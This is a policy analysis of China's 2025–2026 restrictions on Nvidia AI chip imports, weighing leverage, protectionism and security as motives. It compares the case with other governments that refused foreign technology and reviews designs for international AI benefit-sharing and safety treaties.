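In September 2025, Chinese regulators reportedly told companies to cancel orders for Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D. UnHerd, a British commentary site, argued that Beijing was seeking leverage, since trade talks were under way and Chinese companies still preferred Nvidia. The companies had bought twice as many Nvidia H20s as Huawei Ascend chips in 2024 and ordered about $16 billion worth of H20s early in 2025, which made little sense if they expected to give up American chips soon. But Beijing was overruling these companies, so their orders are poor evidence of what it wanted.

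David Sacks thought Beijing was protecting its chipmakers. He had backed H200 sales as a way to make Huawei face American competition in its home market. Four days after Trump announced the sales, Sacks said, based on news reports, that China had figured out the strategy and was "rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg Law's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a similar explanation in November 2026, attributing a "paucity of orders" for the H200 to China's efforts to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

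The security explanation includes fear of backdoors, which the Cyberspace Administration raised when it summoned Nvidia, and fear of a supply cut-off, which the commentator Xiang Ligang stressed. Another explanation is resentment. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The next month the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that some Chinese leaders found these remarks insulting and that officials then looked for ways to discourage H20 purchases.

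Beijing may also have had no single motive. MERICS describes a government balancing self-reliance against the growth of its AI industry. That could mean that the same leaders weighed both goals, or that some officials pursued self-reliance while others tried to get developers the chips they needed.

| Explanation | What Beijing would want | What it should then do |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage for better chips | Newer chips or fewer conditions | Make its terms known, and buy freely once Washington meets them |
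| Leverage in trade talks | Lower tariffs or looser export controls | Raise chips in the talks, and ease its limits as part of a deal |
| Protection | Customers for Chinese chipmakers | Admit foreign chips only where Chinese ones fall short |
| Security | Safe chips and a reliable supply | Keep foreign chips out of important systems, however good they are |
| Resentment | Products not weakened for China | Refuse cut-down chips and welcome full-strength ones |
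| Disagreement among agencies | Different things for different agencies | Approve and block the same chip, and change course for no visible reason |

### Did Beijing name a price?

Beijing does not appear to have said publicly what would persuade it to let Nvidia's chips in. Its officials complained about American restrictions in general. For example, when a reporter asked on 16 November 2026 about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, the foreign ministry's spokesperson replied that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles in AI (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). A government can make that complaint whether or not it intends to buy anything.

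The closest thing to a stated demand appeared in August 2025, when the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted looser export controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as part of a trade deal. It is unclear whether they offered to admit more Nvidia chips in return. Huawei needs this memory for its own chips, so if the report is right, Beijing was asking for help in replacing Nvidia. Using refusal as leverage and protecting domestic chipmakers would then have been parts of one policy, and Beijing would not have been bargaining for a better Nvidia chip.

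### What Beijing did when the offer improved

The H200 was a much better chip than the H20, and Beijing blocked it within weeks. Beijing could still have been bargaining for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. But in July 2026 it began to admit some H200s even though Washington had not improved its terms. A bargainer might do that after concluding that no better offer was coming. It would then want as many chips as its companies could use, whereas Beijing admitted only a small part of what Washington had licensed.

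Protecting domestic chipmakers explains the July decision better than bargaining does. Companies that applied for H200s had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs, and officials wanted them to keep using Chinese chips for inference. Officials would need those explanations to decide how many foreign chips to let in if they were reserving customers for domestic chipmakers, but would have had little reason to ask for them if they were holding out for a better offer.

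Security explains some of Beijing's other choices. Officials discouraged the H20 most strongly for government and security work, and later required state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. But Beijing does not appear to have published evidence of a backdoor. It also let ByteDance and Tencent import H200s, though both companies hold data on hundreds of millions of people.

Fear of a cut-off would explain Beijing's limits on chip imports but not its apparent tolerance of rentals. Chinese companies rented American chips in Malaysia and elsewhere, where Washington could cut them off just as easily, and in November 2026 it moved to do so. Beijing may have tolerated rentals because it could not easily police foreign contracts, or because a company can leave a rented data centre with less waste than one it built around Nvidia's chips. Renting also gave developers computing power without filling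 Chinese data centres with foreign hardware, an advantage for a government protecting its chipmakers.

Resentment may have affected the timing of Beijing's actions in August 2025, soon after Lutnick's remarks. But it explains little of what Beijing did later, when it also blocked the H200, a chip Nvidia had not weakened for the Chinese market.

Disagreement among agencies is the hardest explanation to test, because outsiders would see much the same sequence of decisions under other explanations. In early 2026 Beijing blocked the H200 and then authorised large purchases within weeks. The agencies may have been working against each other, or a united leadership may have changed its mind. The leadership may also have planned from the start to block imports in general while allowing exceptions.

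Beijing probably acted mainly to protect Chinese chipmakers and reduce dependence on the United States. Leverage may have been an added benefit. A government that limits imports for its own reasons can still welcome a better offer, and the public record would look much the same whether or not Beijing had hoped for one.

### Did refusal bring better American offers?

Washington's position was softening before Beijing refused any chips. In July 2025 Washington reversed its ban on the H20, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. Lutnick linked the reversal to Chinese rare-earth magnets. Beijing had restricted rare-earth exports that spring in response to American tariffs, and manufacturers outside China had few other sources. If the magnets were the reason for the reversal, Beijing obtained it by restricting exports rather than by refusing chips.

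The H200 decision is the strongest case for refusal as a bargaining tactic. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D for about four months, and Washington then offered a chip that could train large models. Refusal could have caused this offer even if Beijing had not been bargaining. Sacks wanted American chips to compete with Huawei's inside China, and they could not do that if nobody was buying them, so Washington had to offer something more attractive.

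Other factors may also explain the better offer. Huang was lobbying Trump for a way around the Chinese limits, according to UnHerd. Trump and Xi had agreed to a trade truce in South Korea at the end of October, under which Beijing suspended its newest rare-earth controls for a year. Nvidia had launched its Blackwell generation about a year earlier, so selling the H200 gave away less of the American lead than it would have before then. The offer was not better in every respect, since Washington raised its share of the revenue from 15 to 25 percent.

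Beijing's limits on the H200 tested the tactic for longer, and this time the offer did not improve. Eleven months after Trump's announcement, Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence and that Trump had taken a "very firm line". By then Washington had also restricted chip rentals abroad. Beijing's refusal did not prevent the new rules, but it probably did not cause them either, since they followed the Megaspeed affair and a dispute within the American government.

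The refusal may have failed to move Washington because Washington lost little by it. Nvidia wanted the sales, but the government's 25 percent share would have been worth only about $600 million on the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold in the quarter ending in October 2026, a trivial sum in the federal budget. Washington also collected its share as a tariff when the chips passed through the United States, so it had presumably already received the money for any chips stuck in Hong Kong. American officials who had opposed the sales could also be content to see Beijing block them.

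A buyer gains leverage by refusing only if the seller loses something when the sale falls through. In China's 2004 railway tender, Siemens set its own price and lost the order. In the chip dispute, Nvidia lost the sales but did not control the terms. Beijing could hope that Nvidia would lobby for a better offer, as it did in 2025, but the company's influence in Washington had weakened by November 2026, after Huang resigned.

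### Prices, market shares and developers

The price of a server with eight H200s on China's unofficial market roughly tripled between October 2025 and October 2026. It rose even though Washington had begun to license H200 sales to China, which American law did not allow at all in October 2025. Beijing's import limits and customs checks probably contributed, along with growing demand for AI and American action against smuggling, but nobody has separated these effects.

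The premium over Nvidia's own price was also large. The university notice from October listed H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $62,000 at seven yuan to the dollar, compared with perhaps $25,000 for a licensed chip. Chinese developers lost far less than this $37,000 difference multiplied by the 600,000 chips reportedly in Hong Kong, which is about $22 billion. The price was that high only while the chips were scarce, and most buyers would not have paid it.

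The refusal was a weak signal of resolve at first, because Beijing's first targets were easy to give up. According to Reuters reporting cited by UnHerd, Chinese companies already considered the RTX Pro 6000D overpriced and underpowered, so Washington would have learned little from cancelled orders about how long Beijing was willing to go without a good chip. Giving up the H200 was a greater sacrifice.

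Figures on market share are less reliable than the prices. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. He was then lobbying for looser export rules, and his figure left out smuggled chips and the large number already in Chinese data centres. It was also out of date within a year, since Nvidia's licensed sales resumed in autumn 2026. American controls had closed the market to Nvidia's best chips before Beijing acted, so the fall does not measure the effect of Beijing's refusal.

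Import limits can bring Chinese chipmakers more customers, but building more factories takes time. In June 2025 the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. His estimate may have been too low, and output has probably grown since. But if Huawei could already sell every chip it made, keeping Nvidia out would not have raised Huawei's sales in 2025.

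This is a serious objection to protection as an explanation, but protection can still help Chinese chipmakers over a period of years. Reserving customers for them makes it safer to invest in new factories, and developers who have to use Ascend chips write software for the chips and report faults. The objection may also explain why Beijing let in some H200s in July 2026, when Chinese factories could not meet demand and the imports would have taken few sales from them.

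The clearest reported harm to a developer came from switching to domestic chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had delayed a new model after repeated technical failures in training it on Huawei's Ascend chips, which officials had encouraged it to use. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, the same division of work that Beijing reportedly preferred for the H200 a year later. These problems began before Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, so they show the risks of relying on domestic chips but don't measure the effects of the later refusal.

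A similar effect on Chinese AI as a whole is hard to find. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, written in May 2026, put the American lead in developing advanced models at months rather than years. By then, Beijing had kept out the H200 for several months. Chinese developers had other ways to keep up, such as renting chips abroad, and American companies accused some of them of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. We can't observe whether the gap would have been smaller without the import limits.

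### Chips at the three summits

If Beijing was refusing chips to win concessions on tariffs or export controls, it was using issue linkage, which makes a concession on one subject depend on a concession on another. The chips should then have come up when Trump and Xi negotiated. The two presidents met three times between May and November 2026, and their officials discussed both trade and AI, so Beijing had plenty of opportunities to raise the subject.

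In May, Trump added Huang to his delegation at the last minute, while H200 sales were at an impasse. Yet the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said afterwards that chip export controls had not been discussed, according to CSIS. His statement leaves open whether anyone raised China's import limits. American officials have also given conflicting accounts of such talks before. Lutnick and Bessent disagreed about whether Washington had traded H20 sales for magnets.

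The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May summit does not mention chips or AI. It lists Chinese commitments to buy 200 Boeing aircraft, to buy at least $17 billion of farm products a year, and to address American concerns about rare earths. It also announces a Board of Trade to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods". Advanced chips are among the most sensitive goods the two countries trade, so the board, the main new forum for trade concessions, would not have covered them.

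Beijing was more interested in announcing talks on AI. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson says the presidents agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments. Bessent spoke more narrowly of a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Neither announcement connected the talks to chips.

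CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) concluded that Beijing hoped to prevent new tariffs and export controls while extending the trade truce. These goals gave Beijing a reason to keep relations calm, but it could pursue them without offering to buy H200s.

The easing in July came about two months after the Beijing summit and two months before Xi's visit to Washington. It might have been a gesture of goodwill, but Washington did not respond with a concession on chips. Most of the licensed H200s were still stuck when Xi arrived in September. Stan (2026) observed in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the same executives who had travelled to Beijing in May were about to attend the state dinner, though the trade they cared about had changed little.

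Chinese and US officials discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), so they could easily have linked chips to AI safety. The summit then produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a plan for a dialogue in November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), is four short paragraphs long and does not mention chips.

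The two governments also extended their trade truce by two months. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Washington said they were still working on rare-earth supplies, which Beijing had promised to address in May. Rare earths therefore stayed in the negotiations from one summit to the next, while chip imports do not appear in the published results of any of the summits.

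The two governments' September statements differed even on what to call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Chinese statements kept calling it artificial intelligence. Because the statements differed, one government's silence about chips is weak evidence that nobody discussed them. Silence from both is somewhat stronger evidence, although both could have had reasons to keep a deal quiet.

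### The November summit and the missing dialogue

Washington announced its limits on renting chips to Chinese companies days before the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. If Beijing had made cooperation on AI safety depend on access to chips, this was an obvious moment to withdraw that cooperation. Instead, the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

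The official Chinese account does not use that phrase. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to communicate about AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it presents this as his proposal rather than a joint commitment. Trump warned the same day that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The guardrails probably did not amount to detailed rules.

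Bessent gave the clearest American account the next day. He said both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. He added that competition over AI would not affect this understanding. But neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

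These promises are a weak test of issue linkage because Beijing gave up so little by making them. Xi had already been calling for human control of AI, so he would have had little to gain by withholding a general statement about it. A demanding commitment, such as opening Chinese data centres to inspectors, would be a better test. Beijing might well ask for chips in return.

*Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials said before the meeting that Trump did not intend to raise Nvidia and that the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement. Huang had resigned a week earlier, so the subject was awkward for reasons other than Beijing's limits. The governments also left Shenzhen without completing tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country.

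The outcome of the separate AI dialogue planned for November is unclear. On 8 October a Chinese spokesperson declined to give a date and referred a reporter to the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the talks had not yet happened, and that no public statement specified who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December. The presidents' discussion in Shenzhen may have replaced the dialogue, or officials may have postponed it or met privately.

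The summits provide little evidence that Beijing was using chip imports to win concessions on trade or AI safety. They provide stronger evidence that the issues could be handled separately, because Beijing kept talking about AI safety while it limited H200 imports and after Washington tightened its own rules.

### Beijing's response to proposals to slow AI

By limiting imports, Beijing accepted that its developers would have less computing power for a time. Its public response to proposals for slowing AI development suggests that it was not willing to do so for safety reasons. In September 2026 it dismissed the AI industry's own proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering, according to Stan.

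Beijing's other statements were friendlier to cooperation but avoided limits on development. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). Three days after the visit ended, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

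These positions are compatible with the chip policy if Beijing saw the lost computing power as a temporary loss it had to accept to build its own supply. It could still reject a slowdown that might leave China permanently behind. A country with fewer advanced chips also has reason to suspect that a freeze would preserve its rival's lead. Washington was not offering a slowdown, so Beijing never had to decide whether to accept one in exchange for better chips.

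### How much one case can establish

Whatever its motives, Beijing for well over a year restrained large companies from buying chips they wanted, mostly without publishing a ban. It did not open the market when offered a much better chip. By November 2026, its limits on the H200 had not gained it access to Blackwell chips.

Conclusions about motives are less certain because leverage and protection can lead to the same actions. Suppose an analyst initially considers the two motives equally likely, and estimates that a government seeking leverage would have had a 30 percent chance of blocking the H200 and later admitting a small number, compared with 60 percent for a protective government. After seeing Beijing do this, the analyst should consider protection twice as likely as leverage, which still leaves a one-in-three chance that leverage was the motive. These percentages are invented, but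 the real evidence is about this strong. It also cannot clearly identify one motive if Beijing had both.

Chinese leaders deliberate in secret, and reporters' unnamed sources often either work for companies that want the chips or know only one agency's instructions. A record of one meeting where Chinese leaders discussed what to ask of Washington could overturn a conclusion drawn from months of import permits. Japan's dealings with IBM are easier to interpret because historians know what each side asked for and when they settled.

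China is also an unusual buyer, with its own chipmakers, a very large market and control over most of the world's rare-earth processing. Even if refusing chips helped it get the H200, a smaller country without these advantages could not expect the same result. If refusal did not help China, there is some reason to doubt that it would help a smaller country, though a government offering chips might respond differently if it badly wanted a particular partner.

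The next policy changes could show more clearly than the record so far whether Beijing restricts American chips to gain leverage or to protect Chinese chipmakers. Leverage would look more likely if Washington offered Blackwell chips and Beijing admitted them in large numbers while Chinese chips were still scarce. If Beijing instead reduced H200 permits as Huawei's output grew, with no change in the American terms, protection would look more likely. But Beijing's import decisions would be weak evidence until Nvidia resumed shipping H200s to China.

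## Other governments that refused or restricted foreign AI and digital technology

Most governments have weaker technology companies than China and fewer customers to offer a foreign supplier. India, Ontario, South Africa and France have refused or restricted foreign digital technology since 2015. The United Arab Emirates accepted American chips with heavy conditions, and its case is the only one of the five that is mainly about AI.

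Only some of these governments were bargaining. A government bargains when it holds out for better terms. It retaliates when it gives up a purchase to punish the supplier's country for something else, and it regulates when it applies a general rule to all sellers, whether or not the supplier then changes its offer.

### India and Facebook's Free Basics

In February 2015 Facebook and Reliance, India's fourth-largest mobile company, began to offer free access to Facebook and 36 other websites. Facebook chose the sites and later renamed the service Free Basics. India was important to Facebook, which expected more than 30 percent of its new users worldwide by 2020 to come from there, according to Gulf News' *Inside story of Facebook’s biggest setback*.

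Critics argued that phone companies should treat all websites alike, a principle known as net neutrality. They also feared that Facebook would become the gatekeeper for people who had never seen the rest of the internet. Facebook made concessions while the government was still deciding. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to open the service to any company that wanted to join, and told Indian entrepreneurs in late 2015 that "eminent people" in India would choose the sites.

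In February 2016 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) banned phone companies from charging different prices for different websites. In its *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016*, TRAI argued that plans like Facebook's Free Basics would let companies shape what new users knew, and doubted that people too poor to pay for data would later move to the full internet. Facebook withdrew the service three days after the ruling, according to Scroll.in's *Facebook withdraws Free Basics from India*.

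This was regulation rather than bargaining. TRAI (2016) explained in its press release that it preferred a general rule to judging each plan separately because a rule would give companies certainty. A regulator that wanted a better offer from Facebook would have found separate judgements more useful, because they leave room to negotiate.

Facebook later offered a service that met the objection. Express Wi-Fi, launched commercially in 2017, gave access to the whole internet through public hotspots, but users had to pay (PTI's *Facebook rolls out 'Express Wi-Fi' in India, partners Airtel* (2017)). That was not obviously a better deal for the poor villagers Free Basics was supposed to reach. Indians got cheap data mainly from Jio, a domestic company that started selling 4G service seven months after the ruling. Jio's parent had by then spent years building the network, so the ruling did not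 produce this alternative, and India was fortunate in the timing.

### Ontario's Starlink contract

In November 2024 the Canadian province of Ontario hired Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to connect 15,000 remote homes and businesses for C$100 million. Two senior provincial sources told The Canadian Press that the government saw the deal partly as a way to please Donald Trump's inner circle, which Musk had joined.

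Three months later Premier Doug Ford threatened to cancel the contract over Trump's planned tariffs on Canadian goods. He held off when Trump postponed the tariffs for a month, and cancelled in March 2025 when they took effect. Ford had no complaint about the satellites or the price. He cancelled in retaliation, though his earlier threat was also a bargaining move with a clear condition.

The threat probably did not cause the postponement, because Trump had just won promises on border security from Canada's federal government. The cancellation did not end the tariffs either. That July, Jones reported for Reuters that Trump was threatening a 35 percent tariff on many Canadian goods. SpaceX had no power over tariffs, and the contract was too small to matter in a dispute between two countries.

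Ontario also had no replacement for Starlink. Reevely (2025) reported in *Ontario ditched Starlink. Problem is, it’s got no backup plan* that the other shortlisted bidder, Xplore, had an American controlling shareholder and relied on a single American satellite. Canada's Telesat would start launching comparable satellites in mid-2026 at the earliest. A year after the cancellation, the province was still looking for a partner and had paid SpaceX a settlement that it kept secret. First Nations and mining companies in the north were buying Starlink with their own money.

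### South Africa's ownership rule

South African law requires the holder of an individual telecoms licence to be at least 30 percent owned by historically disadvantaged groups, mainly people whom apartheid excluded from the economy. SpaceX does not sell shares in its local subsidiaries anywhere in the world. It has offered to invest in South Africa instead, including in internet connections for rural schools. Fastest Fibre, a South African broadband site, notes that SpaceX's Starlink service has meanwhile launched in more than 20 other African countries.

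The government is divided over this offer. In December 2025 the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, directed the regulator, ICASA, to accept investment in place of ownership. The parliamentary committee for telecommunications called on him to withdraw the directive, according to BusinessTech's *Storm brewing over Starlink access in South Africa* (2025). In May 2026 ICASA said it could not fully carry out the directive unless parliament changed the law. The committee's chair, Khusela Sangoni Diko, welcomed this in a statement published by the Parliament of South Africa (2026) and named several local companies that already provided satellite internet within the rules.

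Parliament then took up a telecoms bill that left out ownership, van Rooyen reported in August (2026, *SpaceX breaks cover at Icasa satellite spectrum hearings*). In November Sakeliga, a business group, asked the high court to let ICASA accept investment instead of ownership (McLeod, 2026, *Court bid could open the door to Starlink in South Africa*). TechCentral reports that ICASA will oppose the case (2026, *Icasa to fight Sakeliga's court bid over 30% ownership rule*).

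SpaceX had not applied for a licence by August, but it may not have been able to. ICASA's *Notice Regarding Licensing Requirements to Operate Satellite Services* (2026) explains that companies can apply for the main network licence only when the regulator invites applications. Until then, a newcomer has to buy one from an existing holder.

The ownership rule is a regulation that applied to telecoms companies long before Starlink sought to enter South Africa. It has still led to a negotiation, in which SpaceX has offered investment but no shares. Malatsi has tried to move the government's position towards SpaceX's, so the refusal has not won South Africa the terms its law requires. The law stops officials from conceding on ownership, but SpaceX can do without South Africa. If SpaceX sold shares there, other countries might ask for the same, as IBM feared when India asked it to share ownership.

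Waiting also has a downside for SpaceX. The communications lawyer Dominic Cull told McLeod (2025) that Starlink could end up years behind its satellite rivals in South Africa. SpaceX is also contesting a rejection in Namibia, a far smaller market, according to ITWeb. It evidently wants these customers, but so far it has not been willing to give up part of a subsidiary to get them.

### France and American cloud companies

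Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell most of the cloud computing that European companies and public bodies rent. A 2018 American law, the CLOUD Act, allows American authorities to demand data from American companies even when the servers are abroad. In May 2021 the French government announced that ministries should move to the cloud but keep their most sensitive data out of reach of foreign law. It added that American software would be acceptable if French companies ran it under licence.

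Microsoft and Google both agreed to work through French-controlled companies. Microsoft licensed its software to Bleu, a new company owned by the French firms Orange and Capgemini, and Google formed a venture called S3NS under the control of the French defence company Thales. In 2022 France's cybersecurity agency tightened the standard for sensitive data, limiting each shareholder from outside the European Union to 24 percent of a certified provider and all such shareholders together to 39 percent.

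France said which terms it would accept and let the technology in once the suppliers met them, which Beijing has not done publicly with Nvidia. The American companies may have been planning such ventures anyway, because other European customers had the same worry, but the timing suggests that the French rules mattered.

France struggled to carry out the restriction. Its national health data platform had used Microsoft's cloud since 2019. In 2020 the health minister promised to move it within two years, but it was still there in 2025. Bleu and S3NS also depend on Microsoft and Google for software updates, so French control does more to protect the data than to prevent a cut-off by either company.

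### What the United Arab Emirates gave up for chips

The UAE has money and cheap energy but no advanced chipmakers. From 2023 it needed American licences for the best AI chips, and American officials worried that the chips would leak to China. The Emirati AI company G42 responded by removing Huawei equipment from its systems and selling its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, under an agreement that included security assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

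In May 2025 the US and UAE governments announced a much larger plan. Reuters reported that the UAE might be able to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building data centres there. In return, the UAE promised to tighten its rules against chip diversion and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. That November the US government authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 top Nvidia chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

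Huawei was probably the UAE's best source of leverage, because American officials feared that Gulf states would buy Chinese technology if Washington turned them away. The UAE gave up some of that leverage when G42 cut its ties with Chinese suppliers. It got better access by dropping an alternative, whereas a state that refuses technology tries to get better terms by keeping one. But the Trump administration was also more willing than its predecessor to sell chips abroad, so the concessions don't fully explain the better access.

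### American and Chinese offers to other countries

The US government created a programme in July 2025 to sell foreign governments and companies complete packages of American chips, models and software. Companies apply in groups, and the chosen groups get faster export reviews and help with finance. By July 2026 the programme had drawn 78 applications, three times what officials expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported the selection of 33 groups in November.

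No government appears to have publicly turned down one of these packages or won better terms by holding out. This is only weak evidence that buyers are content, because the applications come from sellers and so do not measure foreign demand, and a government that dislikes an offer can let the talks lapse. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) criticises the programme for approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway. If this criticism is right, a foreign government that refused a package would often be refusing an ordinary commercial sale.

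In June 2026, Washington imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all customers (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Access returned on 1 July. The episode gave foreign buyers a new reason for caution, because they had lost access over a dispute between an American company and its own government. *美国AI战略的悖论* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Axios report, quotes an unnamed person in the industry who expected it to make foreign customers more reluctant to buy American AI. Chinese developers publish many strong models for anyone to download, and nobody can withdraw a copy that a government already has, although the government still needs chips to run it.

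In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of AI models, chips and minerals, and it then joined a rival Chinese AI framework. In response, Washington drafted a letter telling 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, quotes its warning that "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." In August it was unclear when Washington would send the letter. The known American response was a stricter condition rather than a better offer, although Kazakhstan has minerals that chipmakers need and might have expected the two powers to compete for it.

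### Which governments could afford to refuse

| Case | Main type of action | Value of the market to the supplier | Alternatives | Who paid for waiting | Change in terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Regulation | Very high | Domestic mobile companies, soon including Jio | Poor people without data plans | Unrestricted service, but no longer free |
| Ontario | Retaliation | Low | None ready | Remote households | None |
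| South Africa | Regulation | Moderate | Other satellite services through local companies | Rural users | Offer of investment, but no shares |
| France | Regulation and bargaining | High | French cloud companies with fewer services | Ministries, which could keep their old systems | Software licences for French-controlled companies |
| UAE | Conditional acceptance | High for its size | Huawei | G42, while it lacked licences | More chips, in return for security and investment |

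France is the only one of the four refusing governments that clearly got what it asked for. Like China, it has a valuable market and capable domestic companies, and its ministries could wait because they already had working computers. Nothing in the public record shows that a government with a small market and no ready alternative got better terms by refusing. There are too few cases to rule this out, and private negotiations may have gone better than the public ones.

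India's large market was not enough to get it a better version of Free Basics. Facebook wanted India more than almost any other country and offered to change who controlled the service, but the regulator objected to the pricing that the whole service depended on. By contrast, France's demand still left Microsoft and Google with a worthwhile business.

South Africa might be able to copy the French arrangement. ICASA's notice allows several companies, each with its own licence, to provide internet over the same satellite network. If SpaceX sold its capacity through companies that already met the ownership rule, it could reach South African customers without selling shares in a subsidiary. However, it would have to share the revenue and give up some control over its service.

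## Designing benefit-sharing and compute-sharing offers that may be refused

France allowed American cloud software once French companies controlled the service. A government that offers AI chips abroad, or uses them to attract members to an AI agreement, can make similar changes to its offer before anyone refuses it. How much it can change depends on what it is sharing.

### Resources, access and money

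*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) report by Dennis and colleagues, divides benefit sharing into three approaches: sharing the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds.

The resources include computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models. A government that has delivered chips can stop sending new ones or withhold software updates, but the old chips keep running unless they can be disabled remotely. Computing power rented from a foreign data centre is less secure for the recipient, because the provider or its government can end access at once. Dennis and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage, since the giver can adjust its support to each user, but a recipient may see it as a reason to refuse. The giver cannot take back training, although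 the people it trains may leave the recipient country. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. The giver also takes a risk, because the recipient may use its new resources to build dangerous systems or to compete with the giver's own companies.

A government with access to a finished system depends on the supplier every day. The company that runs the model can cut off a whole country, and its own government can force it to, as happened with two Anthropic models in June 2026. A tax office or health service that had built its work around the model would then have to find a replacement quickly. Openly published models avoid this problem because users keep their own copies, but this also means the developer cannot recall a model that turns out to help people make weapons. A recipient might also depend on a subsidy to pay for access. In January 2025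 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month, at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries.

Money creates the least technological dependence, since a government can spend it on anything, including another supplier's chips. A legislature or company can stop the next payment but cannot take back what the recipient has already spent. The giver mainly risks losing the money and some control over its use. Recipients have reason to doubt long-term promises, because only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI companies would commit in advance to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investment.

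A state can also create the need that its offer would meet. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading AI state could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to ease the restriction for governments that sign an agreement. A government that refused would be resisting pressure more than turning down help.

### How treaty proposals attract members

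*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and identifies three incentives for joining besides safety itself: joint research, shared technology and trade. It proposes a conditional treaty under which developers could train models above a compute threshold only with rigorous oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Most countries have no company that trains models on this scale, so the limits would place little burden on them and a modest benefit might persuade them to sign.

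Scholefield and colleagues also describe a plan by Robert Trager and others that relies on trade. An international organisation would certify countries that met its safety standards. To stay certified, these countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. This could put strong pressure on outsiders if the United States and China both joined, but much less if only one did, because outsiders could buy from the other.

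*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty to stop work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every intellectual task. Members could not sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. They would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored facilities. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips before leaving. The United States and China would initially run the treaty, and together they could amend it without the other members' consent. A smaller country that joined for the chips would therefore be accepting future rules that it could not block.

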